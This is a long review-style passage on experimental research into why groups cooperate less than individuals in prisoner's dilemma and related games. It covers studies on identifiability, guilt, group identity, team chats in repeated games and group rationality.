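Groups may find it easier to exploit the other side because each member can hide behind the joint decision, while someone who plays alone is plainly responsible for the choice. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995) tested this idea in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*. Groups played a three-choice game, and some members expected the other group to learn how each of them had voted. These members voted less often to defect and more often to cooperate than members whose votes would stay hidden.

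Anonymity towards the other side thus seems to contribute to the gap, but the paper discusses several interpretations of the result. For instance, members may have felt ashamed to be seen exploiting people, or worried about how the other group would treat them afterwards. As in the 1994 experiments, discussions between groups contained more statements of distrust and greed.

Group members cooperate more when outsiders are watching, but being watched by their own partners has the opposite effect. In the Southampton experiment with video links, members defected more when they expected to discuss their choices with their partners.

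### Loyalty and guilt

People may defect more when their partners are watching because groups have a norm of favouring the in-group, the group a person belongs to, at the expense of the out-group it faces. On this view, people feel bound by fairness and reciprocity when they deal with each other as individuals, but feel obliged to put their group first when they act as its members. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which Polemarchus defends the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies.

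The Southampton experiment provides some direct evidence of such a norm. Wildschut and colleagues asked each participant which choice she thought the other two people on her side had wanted her to make. Group members thought the others had wanted them to defect in about half of cases, both when their choices were private and when they expected to discuss them. Individuals, whose neighbours had no stake in the result, thought so in 14–22% of cases.

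When participants expected to discuss their choices, those who thought their neighbours wanted them to defect were much more likely to do so. The link was weaker and not statistically significant when choices were private. The difference between the two conditions was only just significant, so the result needs repeating. Participants also reported this belief after choosing, and some may have attributed to others the preference they had just acted on.

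Self-interest could explain these results without a norm. People who must face their partners afterwards have a selfish reason to please them, because they want to avoid criticism. Wildschut and colleagues acknowledge this argument, and reply that norms may begin as sensible solutions to shared problems and then become obligations. Their experiment cannot separate a sense of duty from the wish to avoid criticism.

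Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, studied leaders who chose for their groups. In their first experiment, leaders who were accountable to their groups defected more than individuals who played for themselves. In the second, the researchers compared accountable leaders with unaccountable ones and considered how prone each leader was to guilt.

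Psychologists measure guilt proneness with questionnaires about everyday situations. One asks people to imagine making a mistake at work for which a co-worker gets the blame, and to rate how likely they would be to feel unhappy and eager to put things right. Among leaders who scored high on guilt proneness, those who were free from their group's scrutiny defected less than those who were accountable to it. These unaccountable leaders did not defect more than individuals to a statistically significant degree, so the discontinuity effect disappeared.

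Wildschut and Insko report that guilt-prone people compete less when they act as individuals, but more when they act as group members and are reminded of their group's interests. In the 2005 experiment on shared categories, the difference in defection between groups and individuals was also larger among guilt-prone participants. These results make sense if guilt depends on whom a person feels responsible for. A leader might feel guiltier about cooperating and being exploited, which lets down the people who relied on the decision, than about defecting against strangers.

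Members who want more money for themselves can also defect and claim that they did it out of concern for their partners, which psychologists call altruistic rationalisation. In the standard experiment, the members share their earnings equally, so a loyal member and a greedy one who pretends to be loyal have the same reason to defect. An observer would have difficulty telling them apart, and members may not be sure of their own motives.

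Accountability does not always make people less cooperative either. Gelfand and Realo found that it made negotiators with individualist values more competitive towards another group and negotiators with strongly collectivist values more cooperative. The negotiations differed from a prisoner's dilemma, but accountability may lead representatives to do whatever they believe their group wants. The British students at Southampton may have assumed that their partners wanted money.

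### What makes people act as a group

The standard experiment changes several things at once when it replaces an individual with a group. The members share their earnings, sit together, talk and make one choice. They may also start to think of the two sides as "us" and "them". Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory implies that this last change could by itself make groups defect more. Tajfel and his colleagues divided British schoolboys according to whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a slide. The boys later gave more money to members of their own category, although the categories meant almost nothing. Psychologists call such categories minimal groups.

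In *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp (2013) separated this sense of identity from shared earnings. Some participants played one against one for themselves, and others played three against three with shared outcomes. In both arrangements, the researchers gave some participants a minimal group label to make them think of themselves as group members. The label increased defection in the prisoner's dilemma in both arrangements, so a sense of group identity could make people defect more even when they played only for themselves.

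A second experiment examined these players' motives using a game in which each side's choice determines only the other side's earnings. A player who gives the opponent less earns nothing extra but ends up further ahead. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the label made people keener to do better than members of the out-group. This differs from the self-interest of *homo economicus*, who would not care how much the other side earned. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma could reflect either motive, because it increases both a player's earnings and their lead.

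The research was part of a doctoral thesis by Böhm (2010), *When does the sheep become a wolf?*, which reports four experiments with real payments. One used the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In this game and in the prisoner's dilemma, group identity was enough to produce a discontinuity effect, but shared earnings alone were not. The fourth experiment indicated that the discussions in the standard procedure may make people think of themselves as a group. If so, some of the effect that other researchers attribute to shared earnings or joint decisions may come from group identity.

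In 2013, Insko and colleagues reported evidence that shared earnings do matter. They studied three features that can make a collection of people look like a unit: common fate (gaining or losing together), physical proximity and similarity. In their first experiment, two sets of three people defected more when the members of each set shared a common fate. In the second, they varied the features in only one set and placed the members of the other set in separate rooms. Both sets defected more when the first set shared a common fate. Proximity and similarity had no consistent effect.

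The researchers used statistical analysis to connect these results to fear and greed. People with a common fate saw their own side as more of a unit, and those who saw it that way were greedier. They also saw an opponent with a common fate as more of a unit, and those who did were more fearful. Like the analysis of the wish to win, this one relies on correlations between participants' answers and their choices.

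Common fate mattered here, but shared earnings alone were not enough in Böhm's thesis. These results may conflict less than they seem to. Sharing earnings did not produce a significant gap in the private condition at Southampton either, but the gap was nine percentage points, and an experiment of that size could easily fail to detect a real effect that large. Sharing earnings may also matter mainly because it makes people feel like a group, which a label can do more directly. The strength of that feeling would then depend on details that varied between the experiments, such as whether people could see one another.

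### Acting as a group and facing one

According to the fear and greed explanation, players fear a group more than an individual opponent, and being in a group makes it easier to be greedy. Both effects are present when two groups play each other, so to separate them an experimenter has to pair a group with an individual and look at each side's choices.

The experiment in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, introduced in the previous section, did this by binding neither side, one side or both to a majority vote. Participants defected least when neither side had to vote, more when one side did, and most when both did. When only one side had to vote, it made no significant difference which one. Acting as a group and facing one thus each reduced cooperation by similar amounts, and the two effects added up.

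Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, also found evidence that both being in a group and playing against one have an effect, though the evidence was stronger for being in a group. In their analysis, distrust helped to explain both effects. This fits badly with the idea that playing against a group causes fear and being in one causes greed. One possible explanation is that people use their own intentions to predict other people's, so a group considering exploitation may expect the other side to be considering it too.

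Mifune and colleagues tested the same four pairings, but found that facing a group did not increase attacks. The pattern therefore depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side can profit from the other's cooperation, cooperation is lower when groups are involved, partly because of how groups behave and partly because of how others see them.

### Understanding the game

In all the explanations so far, groups and individuals want different things or expect different things of their opponents. A rival explanation is that discussion simply helps people understand the game. Some people who decide alone don't notice that defecting pays more in a single round, but in a group, one member who notices can explain it to the others.

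Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found some evidence for this process, which they call smart-strategy persuasion. They had 202 people, mostly students, play a series of ten-round games either alone or in groups of three, with a new opponent each game. In their ordinary version of the prisoner's dilemma, groups were 48 percentage points less likely to cooperate than individuals. The researchers recorded 14 of the groups, and in half of them at least one member recognised that game theory recommends defecting. In all but one, the others agreed every time someone proposed defecting for a higher profit. One participant described how her group decided: "One proposed and explained. We all nodded."

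Gong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example in which a person playing alone has an even chance of discovering that defection pays more. The chance that at least one of three people discovers it is then 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. If whoever discovers it always persuades the others, groups will defect far more often than individuals even though their members are no greedier.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the defection rates from the previous section if we assume that individuals defect only when they have made the discovery. In the American experiments other than the 1990 one, individuals defected 15% of the time on average, so groups of three should have defected just under 40% of the time, but they defected 51% of the time. In the 1990 experiment, individuals defected 5% of the time, which implies 14% for groups, far below the observed 51%. In Japan, individuals defected 26%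 of the time, which implies about 59% for groups, higher than the observed 50%. Better understanding could therefore explain a good part of the gap in some experiments, but not most of the gap in the 1990 experiment.

Groups may also defect more because members who favour defection are more persuasive. Wildschut and colleagues describe research in which the members of three-person groups each chose privately before discussing a joint decision. Groups defected in 91% of cases when two members initially favoured defection, but cooperated in only 48% when two favoured cooperation. If 60% of people initially preferred to cooperate, about 65% of randomly formed groups would cooperate under a simple majority vote, but only about 45% would with this pattern of persuasion.

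The final choices are consistent with three interpretations. Supporters of the rival view can say that the member who favoured defection had the better argument. Wildschut and colleagues interpret the result as showing that members felt they should put their group first, which would also make an appeal to the group's interests persuasive. A third possibility is that social support matters, because people who would hesitate to exploit someone when acting alone may do so once a partner approves.

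The two Southampton experiments provide a clearer test because group members did not talk to their partners, yet they still defected more than individuals. In the experiment on power, everyone had also gone through worked examples and a quiz before playing. Groups can therefore defect more without discussion, though discussion may widen the gap.

Groups might overlook how their choice in one round affects the opponent's choice in the next. In *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences*, individuals and members of groups played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some of them had to predict this effect for the first two rounds. Groups defected less when they had made this prediction, while individuals defected little in either case.

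A simple question changed the groups' behaviour, which suggests that discussion had not given them a full understanding of the game. They seem to have understood what they would gain immediately by defecting better than what they would lose later. This fits the earlier finding that groups cooperate far more with opponents who play tit-for-tat. It also fits the argument by Lodewijkx and colleagues that groups reciprocate cautiously. That argument draws on a theory that people cooperate when they want mutual cooperation and expect it from the other side. Better understanding can make groups more cooperative in a repeated game and less cooperative in a single round, so it does not by itself predict that they will defect.

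In 2007, Wildschut and Insko reviewed the evidence and concluded that fear and greed generally explained it better than group discussion did. One of their arguments was based on a finding from the meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues, that the gap between groups and individuals widens when the two sides talk to each other. Fear and greed would explain this, because distrustful groups are slower to believe promises and greedy groups are more willing to exploit them.

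Insko had helped to develop the fear and greed explanation, so he was not a neutral reviewer, but the review's conclusion agrees with the experiments on withdrawal and with those in which group members never talked to each other. Wildschut and Insko also discussed an alternative by the psychologist Joachim Krueger, which involves neither discussion nor stronger motives. Krueger proposed that people expect others to choose as they do, but expect this much less of an out-group than of their own group. A player who expects the opponent to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, and a group facing another group would have less of one. Wildschut and Insko objected that Krueger had confused the question of whether groups are more competitive than individuals with the question of whether conflict with an out-group makes people cooperate more within their own group.

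They accepted that nobody could yet fully explain the discontinuity effect. Gong and colleagues found a result that neither of the main views predicts. In a second version of their game, each side could pay to reduce its risk of a large loss. Paying also reduced the other side's risk by a smaller amount, and if both paid, the risk disappeared. The average payoffs were the same as in the ordinary version, so a player who cared only about average earnings would still defect by not paying. In this version, groups were 31 percentage points more likely to cooperate than individuals.

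The recordings show that groups found it harder to recognise defection as the best strategy when payoffs were uncertain. Only 17% of the recorded groups had a member who recognised this, and 11 of the 30 groups rejected a proposal to defect at least once, mostly because of risk. Failing to find the best strategy could make groups behave more like individuals, but it does not explain why they cooperated more than individuals. Gong and colleagues suggest that members did not want to be blamed if their partners suffered a large loss, and also felt some pressure to be nice. Avoiding blame seems the simpler explanation, because paying protected their own group as well as the other side.

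## Repeated games with changing opponents

In the psychologists' standard experiment, each group has a single opponent. Economists usually have people play several repeated games, each against a new, anonymous opponent. In two such experiments, teams at first cooperated less than individuals, in line with the discontinuity effect, but with experience they came to cooperate more.

### Why economists change the opponents

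The first round of a supergame is especially informative because neither player has seen how the new opponent plays. A player who defects in that round may be selfish or may distrust strangers, but can't be retaliating against the new opponent. In later rounds, a player's choices reflect both its own intentions and its reactions to the other side. Two teams that both want to cooperate may defect for ten rounds because one of them was cautious at the start.

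New opponents also give players a chance to use what they have learned. A team that realises in round eight that it should have cooperated from the start may be unable to repair the relationship, but it can try a different plan with its next opponent, who knows nothing about its record. Researchers can see how experience changes behaviour by comparing the first rounds of successive supergames.

The opponents all come from the same session, however, so players can influence people they never meet. If one team exploits another, the victim may start its next supergame by defecting against a third team. Cooper and Kagel (2023) therefore treat each session's average as one observation in the main tests of *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*. The 220 participants in their main comparison yield only 12 observations, six for teams and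 six for individuals.

### Games of ten rounds

In 2016, the economists John Kagel and Peter McGee compared 52 individuals with 51 two-person teams in a series of ten-round supergames with the 105/75 payoffs. Teammates stayed together for the whole session and discussed their choices in a private text chat. Each teammate received the full amount the team earned, and so had as much at stake as someone playing alone.

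In the first round of the first supergame, 61.5% of individuals and 41.2% of teams cooperated. By the sixth supergame, the rate for teams had risen to 74.5%, while the rate for individuals had hardly changed, at 57.7%.

The chats show why so many teams defected at first. According to Cooper and Kagel, 22 of the 24 defecting teams in the coded conversations did so for safety, to be sure of earning 75 instead of risking 5. Of the 17 teams that cooperated, 12 hoped to get the other side to cooperate as well. In the psychologists' terms, the defecting teams acted mostly out of fear. In Wildschut and Insko's questionnaires, by contrast, the wish to earn more than the other side distinguished group members from individuals better than distrust did. People may find it easier to tell a teammate that they want to be careful than that they want to exploit someone, so the chats could understate greed.

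Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, even though they had less to gain from it at first. In the early supergames, cooperating in the first round raised expected earnings for the whole supergame by 92 units for individuals but only 22 for teams, because teams faced other distrustful teams.

Near the end of each supergame, teams started defecting earlier than individuals. With experience, teams had moved away from the *homo economicus* prediction at the start of the game, but near the end they were closer to it than individuals were. Both tendencies suit a team that wants to earn as much as it can from opponents who cooperate conditionally. Such a team cooperates while profitable rounds remain and tries to defect just before its opponent does.

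Teams at first behaved as if they deferred to their more cautious member, and later as if they usually deferred to the more cooperative one. Suppose a team cooperates only if both of its members would have cooperated alone. If 61.5% of individuals cooperate, about 38% of two-person teams should do so, which is close to the 41% in the first supergame. By the sixth supergame, the same rule predicts 33%, less than half the actual rate of 75%. If a team instead cooperates when either member would have done so alone, the prediction for the sixth supergame is 82%, which is much closer. The calculation is rough because team members learn from different experiences than people who play alone.

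### Games of uncertain length

Cooper and Kagel used the same payoffs and procedures, again with Ohio State University students, but gave each supergame a 90% chance of continuing after every round, so supergames lasted ten rounds on average. With these payoffs, grim trigger is a better plan than always defecting if the opponent has more than a 26% chance of also playing it. The threshold was the same in the ten-round game, so cooperation was equally risky in the two experiments by this measure. However, selfish and fully rational players could sustain cooperation only in this one.

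Cooper and Kagel compared 104 individuals with 58 teams of two. Teams took longer to decide and completed fewer supergames, so the comparison included only supergames that both teams and individuals had reached. They also used the same random draws to set supergame lengths in matched team and individual sessions.

Their main measure is mutual cooperation, the share of pairs in which both sides cooperated, which is usually much lower than the share of players who cooperated. For instance, if 60% of players cooperate and opponents choose independently, both sides cooperate in 36% of pairs. The table gives first-round figures for both experiments. "Later" means the sixth supergame in the first row and the last supergame that both teams and individuals completed in the other two rows.

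| Game and measure | Individuals, first supergame | Teams, first supergame | Individuals, later | Teams, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, players who cooperated | 61.5% | 41.2% | 57.7% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, mutual cooperation | 46.2% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 52.0% |
| 90% chance of another round, mutual cooperation | 19.2% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 55.2% |

In the game of uncertain length, mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 16 of the 29 pairs of teams, and from 10 to 19 of the 52 pairs of individuals. The increase was statistically significant for teams but not for individuals. When Cooper and Kagel compared session averages, the difference between the two increases was only marginally significant (p = 0.075). It was significant at the 5% level in regressions that accounted for the length of the supergames and the players' earlier experience. The same reversal occurred in both experiments, which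 makes chance a less likely explanation, although the participants came from one university.

Players who cooperated in the first round also earned more. Teams that cooperated averaged 91 units per round, compared with 83 for teams that did not. Individuals who cooperated averaged 90, compared with 85 for those who did not. In many other games, teams learn faster than individuals how to earn more, and here that meant learning to cooperate.

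Inexperienced individuals did not respond to the length of the game as theory predicts. They achieved mutual cooperation more than twice as often in the first ten-round supergame as in the first supergame of uncertain length, although selfish players can sustain cooperation only when the length is uncertain. By the seventh supergame, the difference was no longer significant. People's behaviour in their first supergame may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond to incentives once they understand them.

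### Good and bad starts

Teams were more likely than individuals to keep doing what they had done before. Cooper and Kagel counted how often the outcome changed from one round to the next, for example from mutual defection to one side cooperating. It changed 1.43 times per supergame between individuals and 0.85 times between teams. Of the pairs of individuals who both cooperated in the first round, 8.9% had a different outcome in the second round and 16.0% in the third. For pairs of teams, the figures were 0% and 1.4%.

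Mutual defection also lasted longer between teams. The outcome changed in the next round only 1.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% between individuals. This could explain part of what psychologists have found. If groups are distrustful at first and rarely change course afterwards, an experiment with one opponent will show a lasting gap between groups and individuals, even if the same groups would cooperate more with a second opponent. In Takemura and Yuki's experiment in Japan, the gap indeed did not change significantly over ten rounds. But the Japanese groups could send someone to talk to the other side before every decision, which gave them a way to recover from mutual defection that the Ohio teams lacked.

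Between supergames, teams were more likely to switch from defection to cooperation than the reverse. Teams that started one supergame by defecting switched to cooperation at the start of the next 19% of the time, while teams that started by cooperating switched to defection 9% of the time. For individuals, the rates were 25% and 20%. Individuals were thus slightly more likely than teams to switch to cooperation, but more than twice as likely to switch away from it.

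### What teammates wrote to each other

Team chats have an advantage over psychologists' questionnaires because teammates write while they are still deciding and need to convince each other. But the chats are not simple to interpret, because a team might discuss an idea in one supergame and act on it two supergames later without mentioning it again. Cooper and Kagel therefore had two graduate students read each team's conversations alongside its choices and independently identify its plan for each supergame.

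The share of teams that planned to defect in every round fell from 55% in the first supergame to 34% in the sixth. Of the 32 teams that began with this plan, 20 had a cooperative plan in their last supergame, while only 3 of the 26 teams that began with a cooperative plan ended up always defecting. The most common cooperative plans were versions of grim trigger, including lenient ones in which a team defects permanently only after its opponent has defected two or three times.

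Distrust was again the most common reason for planning to defect, and 42% of these teams mentioned it before their first choice. Another 20% thought only about immediate earnings. Some of them wanted the 175 that comes from defecting against a cooperator, so greed also played a part. And 19% discussed how their choice might affect later rounds but defected anyway, perhaps because they considered cooperation too risky.

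Before a team could change its plan, it had to realise that both sides would earn more by cooperating and then find a way to coordinate without talking to the other side. Teams usually tried to lead by example, cooperating for a few rounds in the hope that their opponents would understand the signal and follow. The coders found this reason in 53% of the cases where a team switched to cooperation on its own initiative. In another 24%, the team mainly wanted to find out what kind of opponent it had.

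A team risks little by leading by example when many rounds remain. Under the 105/75 payoffs, a team that cooperates while its opponent defects loses 70 units compared with defecting. Each later round of mutual cooperation earns it 30 more than mutual defection would, so three such rounds more than make up for the loss. Some teams discussed this trade-off. A selfish team could reason the same way, so the rise in cooperation does not show that teams became more generous. Cooper and Kagel think the teams were solving a coordination problem, not relying on their opponents' kindness.

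The chats also show why teams so rarely changed their choice. Cooper and Kagel found that after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, teammates who discussed only changing their choice did so 54% of the time, while those who also discussed keeping it changed it only 13% of the time. Both teammates had to agree to a change, and when they disagreed, they usually kept the same choice. An individual player has no teammate who can object to a change.

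Inferring players' plans from their choices alone can be misleading. Researchers usually do this with a statistical method that finds the mixture of strategies most likely to have produced the choices. For teams in the first three supergames, the estimated shares were 54% for versions of tit-for-tat and 3% for versions of grim trigger. The coders, who read the teams' conversations, put these shares at 16% and 31%. Most teams planned only a few rounds ahead and then improvised, and an improvised attempt to restore cooperation can look just like tit-for-tat. Individuals have no conversations to read, so comparing their strategies with those of teams requires the less accurate statistical method.

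### Having a partner and deciding with one

Unlike individuals, team members make choices that affect a teammate's earnings, and they decide together. To separate these two differences, Cooper and Kagel ran four more sessions in which one member of each pair, the decider, made every choice. The other, the silent partner, received the same earnings and saw everything that happened, but could not communicate with the decider.

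The deciders behaved much like individuals. In the matched sessions, first-round mutual cooperation in the first supergame was 25% for deciders with silent partners, 26% for individuals and 16% for teams. By the last common supergame, it had risen to 56% for deciders, 44% for individuals and 68% for teams. Deciders' outcomes were also the least stable, changing 1.89 times per supergame, compared with 1.29 for individuals and 0.87 for teams.

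None of the differences between deciders and individuals were statistically significant, and Cooper and Kagel conclude that joint decisions and the discussion behind them explain most of the difference between teams and individuals. With only four sessions, they could have missed a moderate effect. By the last supergame, deciders' rate of mutual cooperation was halfway between those of individuals and teams, so responsibility for a partner may still have influenced learning somewhat.

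The result fits the Southampton experiment with video links, in which sharing earnings made no clear difference unless participants expected to discuss their choices afterwards. A silent partner can watch but cannot question or criticise. Responsibility for another person does affect choices in some other games. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson in which players chose between a safe payoff of 8 and a risky option that paid 9 or 1, depending on the opponent's choice. About a third of players changed their choice when a silent partner shared the outcome, and 90% of those became more cautious.

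Cooper and Kagel could not separate the effect of deciding jointly from the effect of discussion, because two people can't agree on a choice without communicating in some way. They cite research on other games, where teams did better than individuals only if both members could talk freely. One-way messages, or an exchange of proposed choices without reasons, were not enough.

### Fixed opponents and opponents who change every round

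Teams can cooperate more than individuals even when opponents don't change. In Kamei's *Power of joint decision-making in a finitely-repeated dilemma*, students at the University of Michigan played a single game of 15 rounds, either alone or in pairs that chatted by computer for a minute before each decision. Each side received 40 points per round and decided how many to put into a shared account. Every point in the account gave each side 0.8 points, so a side lost 0.2 points for each point it contributed, while the other side gained 0.8. A selfish side would contribute nothing, but each side earned 64 points if both contributed everything, compared with 40 if neither contributed.

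Against a fixed opponent, pairs contributed about 70% of their points at the start. Their contributions rose to around 80% and stayed there until round 13, then fell sharply. Individuals' contributions fell steadily throughout the game. Pairs contributed significantly more than individuals in every round except the first two and the last. As in Kagel and McGee's experiment, the pairs' cooperation seems to have depended on having more rounds left to play.

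In other sessions, Kamei changed the opponents after every round, so two pairs had only a 14% chance of meeting again in the next round. This removed most of the incentive to build a relationship, which remains when opponents change only after each supergame. Pairs again started with high contributions, and often contributed significantly more than individuals in the first eight rounds. Their contributions then fell quickly, and by the later rounds were no longer significantly higher than those of individuals.

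The members of a pair sat next to each other in these sessions but could communicate only by computer. Kamei repeated both versions with partners who did not know each other's identity. Against a fixed opponent, these anonymous pairs contributed less than the pairs who sat together, but their contributions rose until round 11 and were often significantly higher than those of individuals. When the opponent changed every round, the anonymous pairs contributed slightly less than individuals. Knowing one's partner therefore raised contributions in both versions, but only pairs with a fixed opponent kept their contributions high.

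Kamei also asked members before each chat how much they would contribute if they could decide for the pair. When the opponent was fixed, the average contribution after the chat was higher than these private preferences. When the opponent changed, it was lower for all anonymous pairs and for the less generous half of the pairs who sat together. Whether discussion raised or lowered cooperation therefore depended largely on whether pairs kept the same opponent. This evidence is weaker than that from the contributions themselves, because members were not paid for their answers and their preferences in later rounds already reflected earlier experience.

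Kamei's pairs never had the early deficit that the Ohio teams had. One likely reason is that cooperating was much less risky. The calculation that gave 26% for the 105/75 payoffs also works for Kamei's game if each side contributes either everything or nothing. Two sides that always contribute earn 960 points each over 15 rounds, and two that never contribute earn 600. A side that plays grim trigger, contributing until its opponent gives nothing, earns 592 against an opponent that never contributes, only 8 points less than if it had never contributed either. Grim trigger is therefore better than never contributing if the opponent has more than about a 2.4% chance of playing it too, so even a very distrustful team should try cooperating. Once teams start well, their tendency to keep doing the same thing helps them continue cooperating.

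Each version had only 16 pairs, which makes eight independent matches when opponents were fixed. Players could also contribute any amount from 0 to 40, so a cautious pair could cooperate partially instead of choosing between full cooperation and none. That could also help explain why pairs did so well against an opponent they could not replace.

### Random errors

The experiments discussed so far let players see what their opponents chose. Firms often have to guess, for example when a competitor's sales rise and they can't tell whether it has secretly cut its prices. *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies* (Cason and Mui, 2019) studied games of uncertain length in which chance sometimes turned an intended choice into its opposite. Players picked a complete strategy from a long list instead of choosing round by round.

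Groups of three and individuals cooperated at similar rates overall, and both chose "always defect" more than any other strategy. But groups chose tit-for-tat and forgiving strategies more often than individuals did. A forgiving strategy returns to cooperation after punishing a defection. This helps when players defect by mistake, because two players using grim trigger, which never forgives, would stop cooperating for good after a single mistake.

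In the Amsterdam experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues, by contrast, errors made group representatives less cooperative than individuals. The Amsterdam representatives decided alone and reacted to each small gift as it came. Cason and Mui's groups discussed their choice and had to plan how to respond to a defection, which may have made them less likely to take accidents personally. The two designs differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

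Cason and Mui also ran a version without errors, in which both groups and individuals cooperated 80–90% of the time. Cooper and Kagel point out that the payoffs in that version made cooperation very safe. They calculated a threshold of 26% for their own game, but the threshold was only 5% in Cason and Mui's, which left little room for groups and individuals to differ. The threshold was even lower in Kamei's game, yet the cooperation rates of pairs and individuals diverged widely, so a low threshold does not guarantee that individuals will cooperate as much as groups.

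### Uncertain payoffs

Gong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the Ohio experiments. Their groups also played a series of ten-round games against changing opponents, with a median of eight games, but were 48 percentage points less likely to cooperate than individuals when payoffs were certain. This figure covers all rounds of all games, whereas the Ohio figures above cover only first rounds, when experienced teams cooperated most. Teams in Kagel and McGee's experiment defected earlier than individuals towards the end of games. Gong and colleagues also do not report how the gap between groups and individuals changed from game to game, so it could have narrowed with experience.

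That may not explain such a large difference. Their groups had three members, who talked aloud in a room with other groups and could decide by majority if they disagreed. The payoffs were losses instead of gains, and only about a fifth of the participants received their earnings from a game. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and the reversal with experience may not occur in every setting.

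Groups cooperated less than individuals when payoffs were certain, but more when payoffs were uncertain. Most of this reversal came from individuals, who were 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate under uncertainty, while groups were 24 points more likely. Any explanation therefore has to account for both changes. Earlier experiments that Gong and colleagues cite also found that individuals cooperate less, and learn to cooperate more slowly, when payoffs are uncertain.

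Caution could explain why groups behaved differently in the two kinds of game. Under the 105/75 payoffs, defecting is the safe choice because it guarantees at least 75, and inexperienced Ohio teams chose it mainly for safety. In Gong and colleagues' uncertain game, cooperating was the safer choice. Groups may prefer whichever option protects their members from the worst outcome, which would make them less cooperative in some dilemmas and more cooperative in others, even if they cared just as much about the other side. But this explanation combines results from two very different experiments, and neither tested it directly.

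### Talking to the opponent

Economists and psychologists seem to have reached opposite conclusions about how communication between opponents affects the gap between groups and individuals. In the meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues, the gap was larger when the two sides could communicate freely. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) allowed unrestricted communication between opponents in finitely repeated games, and 95–100% of both two-person teams and individuals cooperated in the first round. In Kagel and McGee's experiment, where opponents could not talk to each other, inexperienced teams cooperated only 41% of the time, compared with 62% for individuals. Communication thus seems to have raised cooperation more among teams than among individuals.

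The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the gap between groups and individuals can widen even when talking makes groups more cooperative. In the two Southampton experiments, group members defected less often when they had talked to the other side than when they had no contact with it. Both fields therefore have evidence that talking helps groups, but they disagree about whether it helps groups as much as it helps individuals.

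Several differences between the designs could explain this:

- **Who talks.** In the psychologists' standard procedure, only one member of a group attends the 15-second meeting with the other side, so the other two hear about the opponent's promise second-hand. Kagel placed no such restriction on communication between opponents.
- **Which rounds count.** Kagel's figure is for the first round, while psychologists usually average over the whole game. Teams could agree to cooperate, do so once and break the agreement later.
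- **The number of rounds.** Some of the psychologists' experiments last a single round, so a side that breaks its promise faces no retaliation. In a ten-round game, it risks losing up to nine rounds of mutual cooperation.
- **The size of the groups.** Kagel's teams had two members and the psychologists' groups usually have three.

The last of these is the least likely explanation, because McGlynn and Harding found that groups of two behaved like larger ones, although their groups always faced an individual. The number of rounds can explain why promises mean less in the single-round experiments, but not the gap in the standard ten-round experiment, where groups also expected further rounds and still defected about half the time.

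The choice of round probably matters more. Kagel describes how players restored cooperation after an early defection, usually by compensating the injured side, so some of their agreements broke down. Teams and individuals could therefore have differed in later rounds despite a first-round rate near 100%. But Takemura and Yuki's groups defected more than individuals in the first round too, even though they had already talked to the other side.

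This makes the way groups communicate the most promising explanation. In Kagel's experiment, opponents talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. Many Ohio teams took several rounds or even several supergames to work this out on their own, and then could not tell their opponents. One of them complained that "this is all so hard without communication". An unrestricted conversation can give both sides the idea and reassure each that the other has understood it. Fifteen seconds may be enough for two individuals who only have to trust each other. A group's representative also has to persuade two partners who were not at the meeting, one of whom may argue that the opponents are lying.

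Motives could matter as well. The Ohio teams defected mainly out of distrust, and a credible promise can remove distrust but does not reduce greed. An experimenter could test whether representation or motives matter more by having whole groups talk to each other in some sessions and only their representatives in others, with the same payoffs, time limits and number of rounds.

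## Bargaining, trust, giving and public goods

Researchers have also compared groups with individuals in many games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Two 2012 reviews of this work concluded that groups usually behave more like *homo economicus* than individuals do. This claim is broader than the discontinuity effect. It implies that groups will be less generous and less trusting, but will cooperate when cooperation benefits them.

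### What "more rational" means

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, argue that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts, and that individuals are more subject to biases, limited reasoning ability and social considerations. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) reached much the same conclusion in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, a review of 25 years of research by psychologists and economists. Sutter and Kocher had run several of the experiments themselves.

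Neither review claims that this always holds. Kugler and colleagues note that groups may be less selfish than individuals when cooperation could bring a large gain and the worst outcome is not very bad. Groups may also be less rational in highly competitive settings such as auctions, where they have sometimes overbid more than individuals. Another exception is Kagel and McGee's ten-round games, in which experienced teams cooperated more than individuals.

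The word "rational" here covers two properties, clear reasoning and selfishness. Clear reasoning means understanding the game, judging what the other players will do and working out which choice best serves one's aims. Selfishness means caring only about one's own payoff. *Homo economicus* has both properties, but a real player who values other people's earnings may reason perfectly, and a selfish one may misunderstand the game. If groups make the choice predicted for *Homo economicus* more often than individuals do, they may be reasoning better, caring less about others, or both.

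Kugler and colleagues divide a decision into understanding the rules, forming expectations about the other side, and choosing according to one's preferences. Groups could differ from individuals at each step, because members can correct each other's mistakes, encourage each other's distrust, or support each other's greed. Few of the experiments measured expectations directly, so it is often unclear which step caused a difference.

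Some tasks test reasoning without involving generosity. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85% of individuals chose it anyway. Groups of two or three make this mistake less often, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist's summary of an article by Charness and Sutter.

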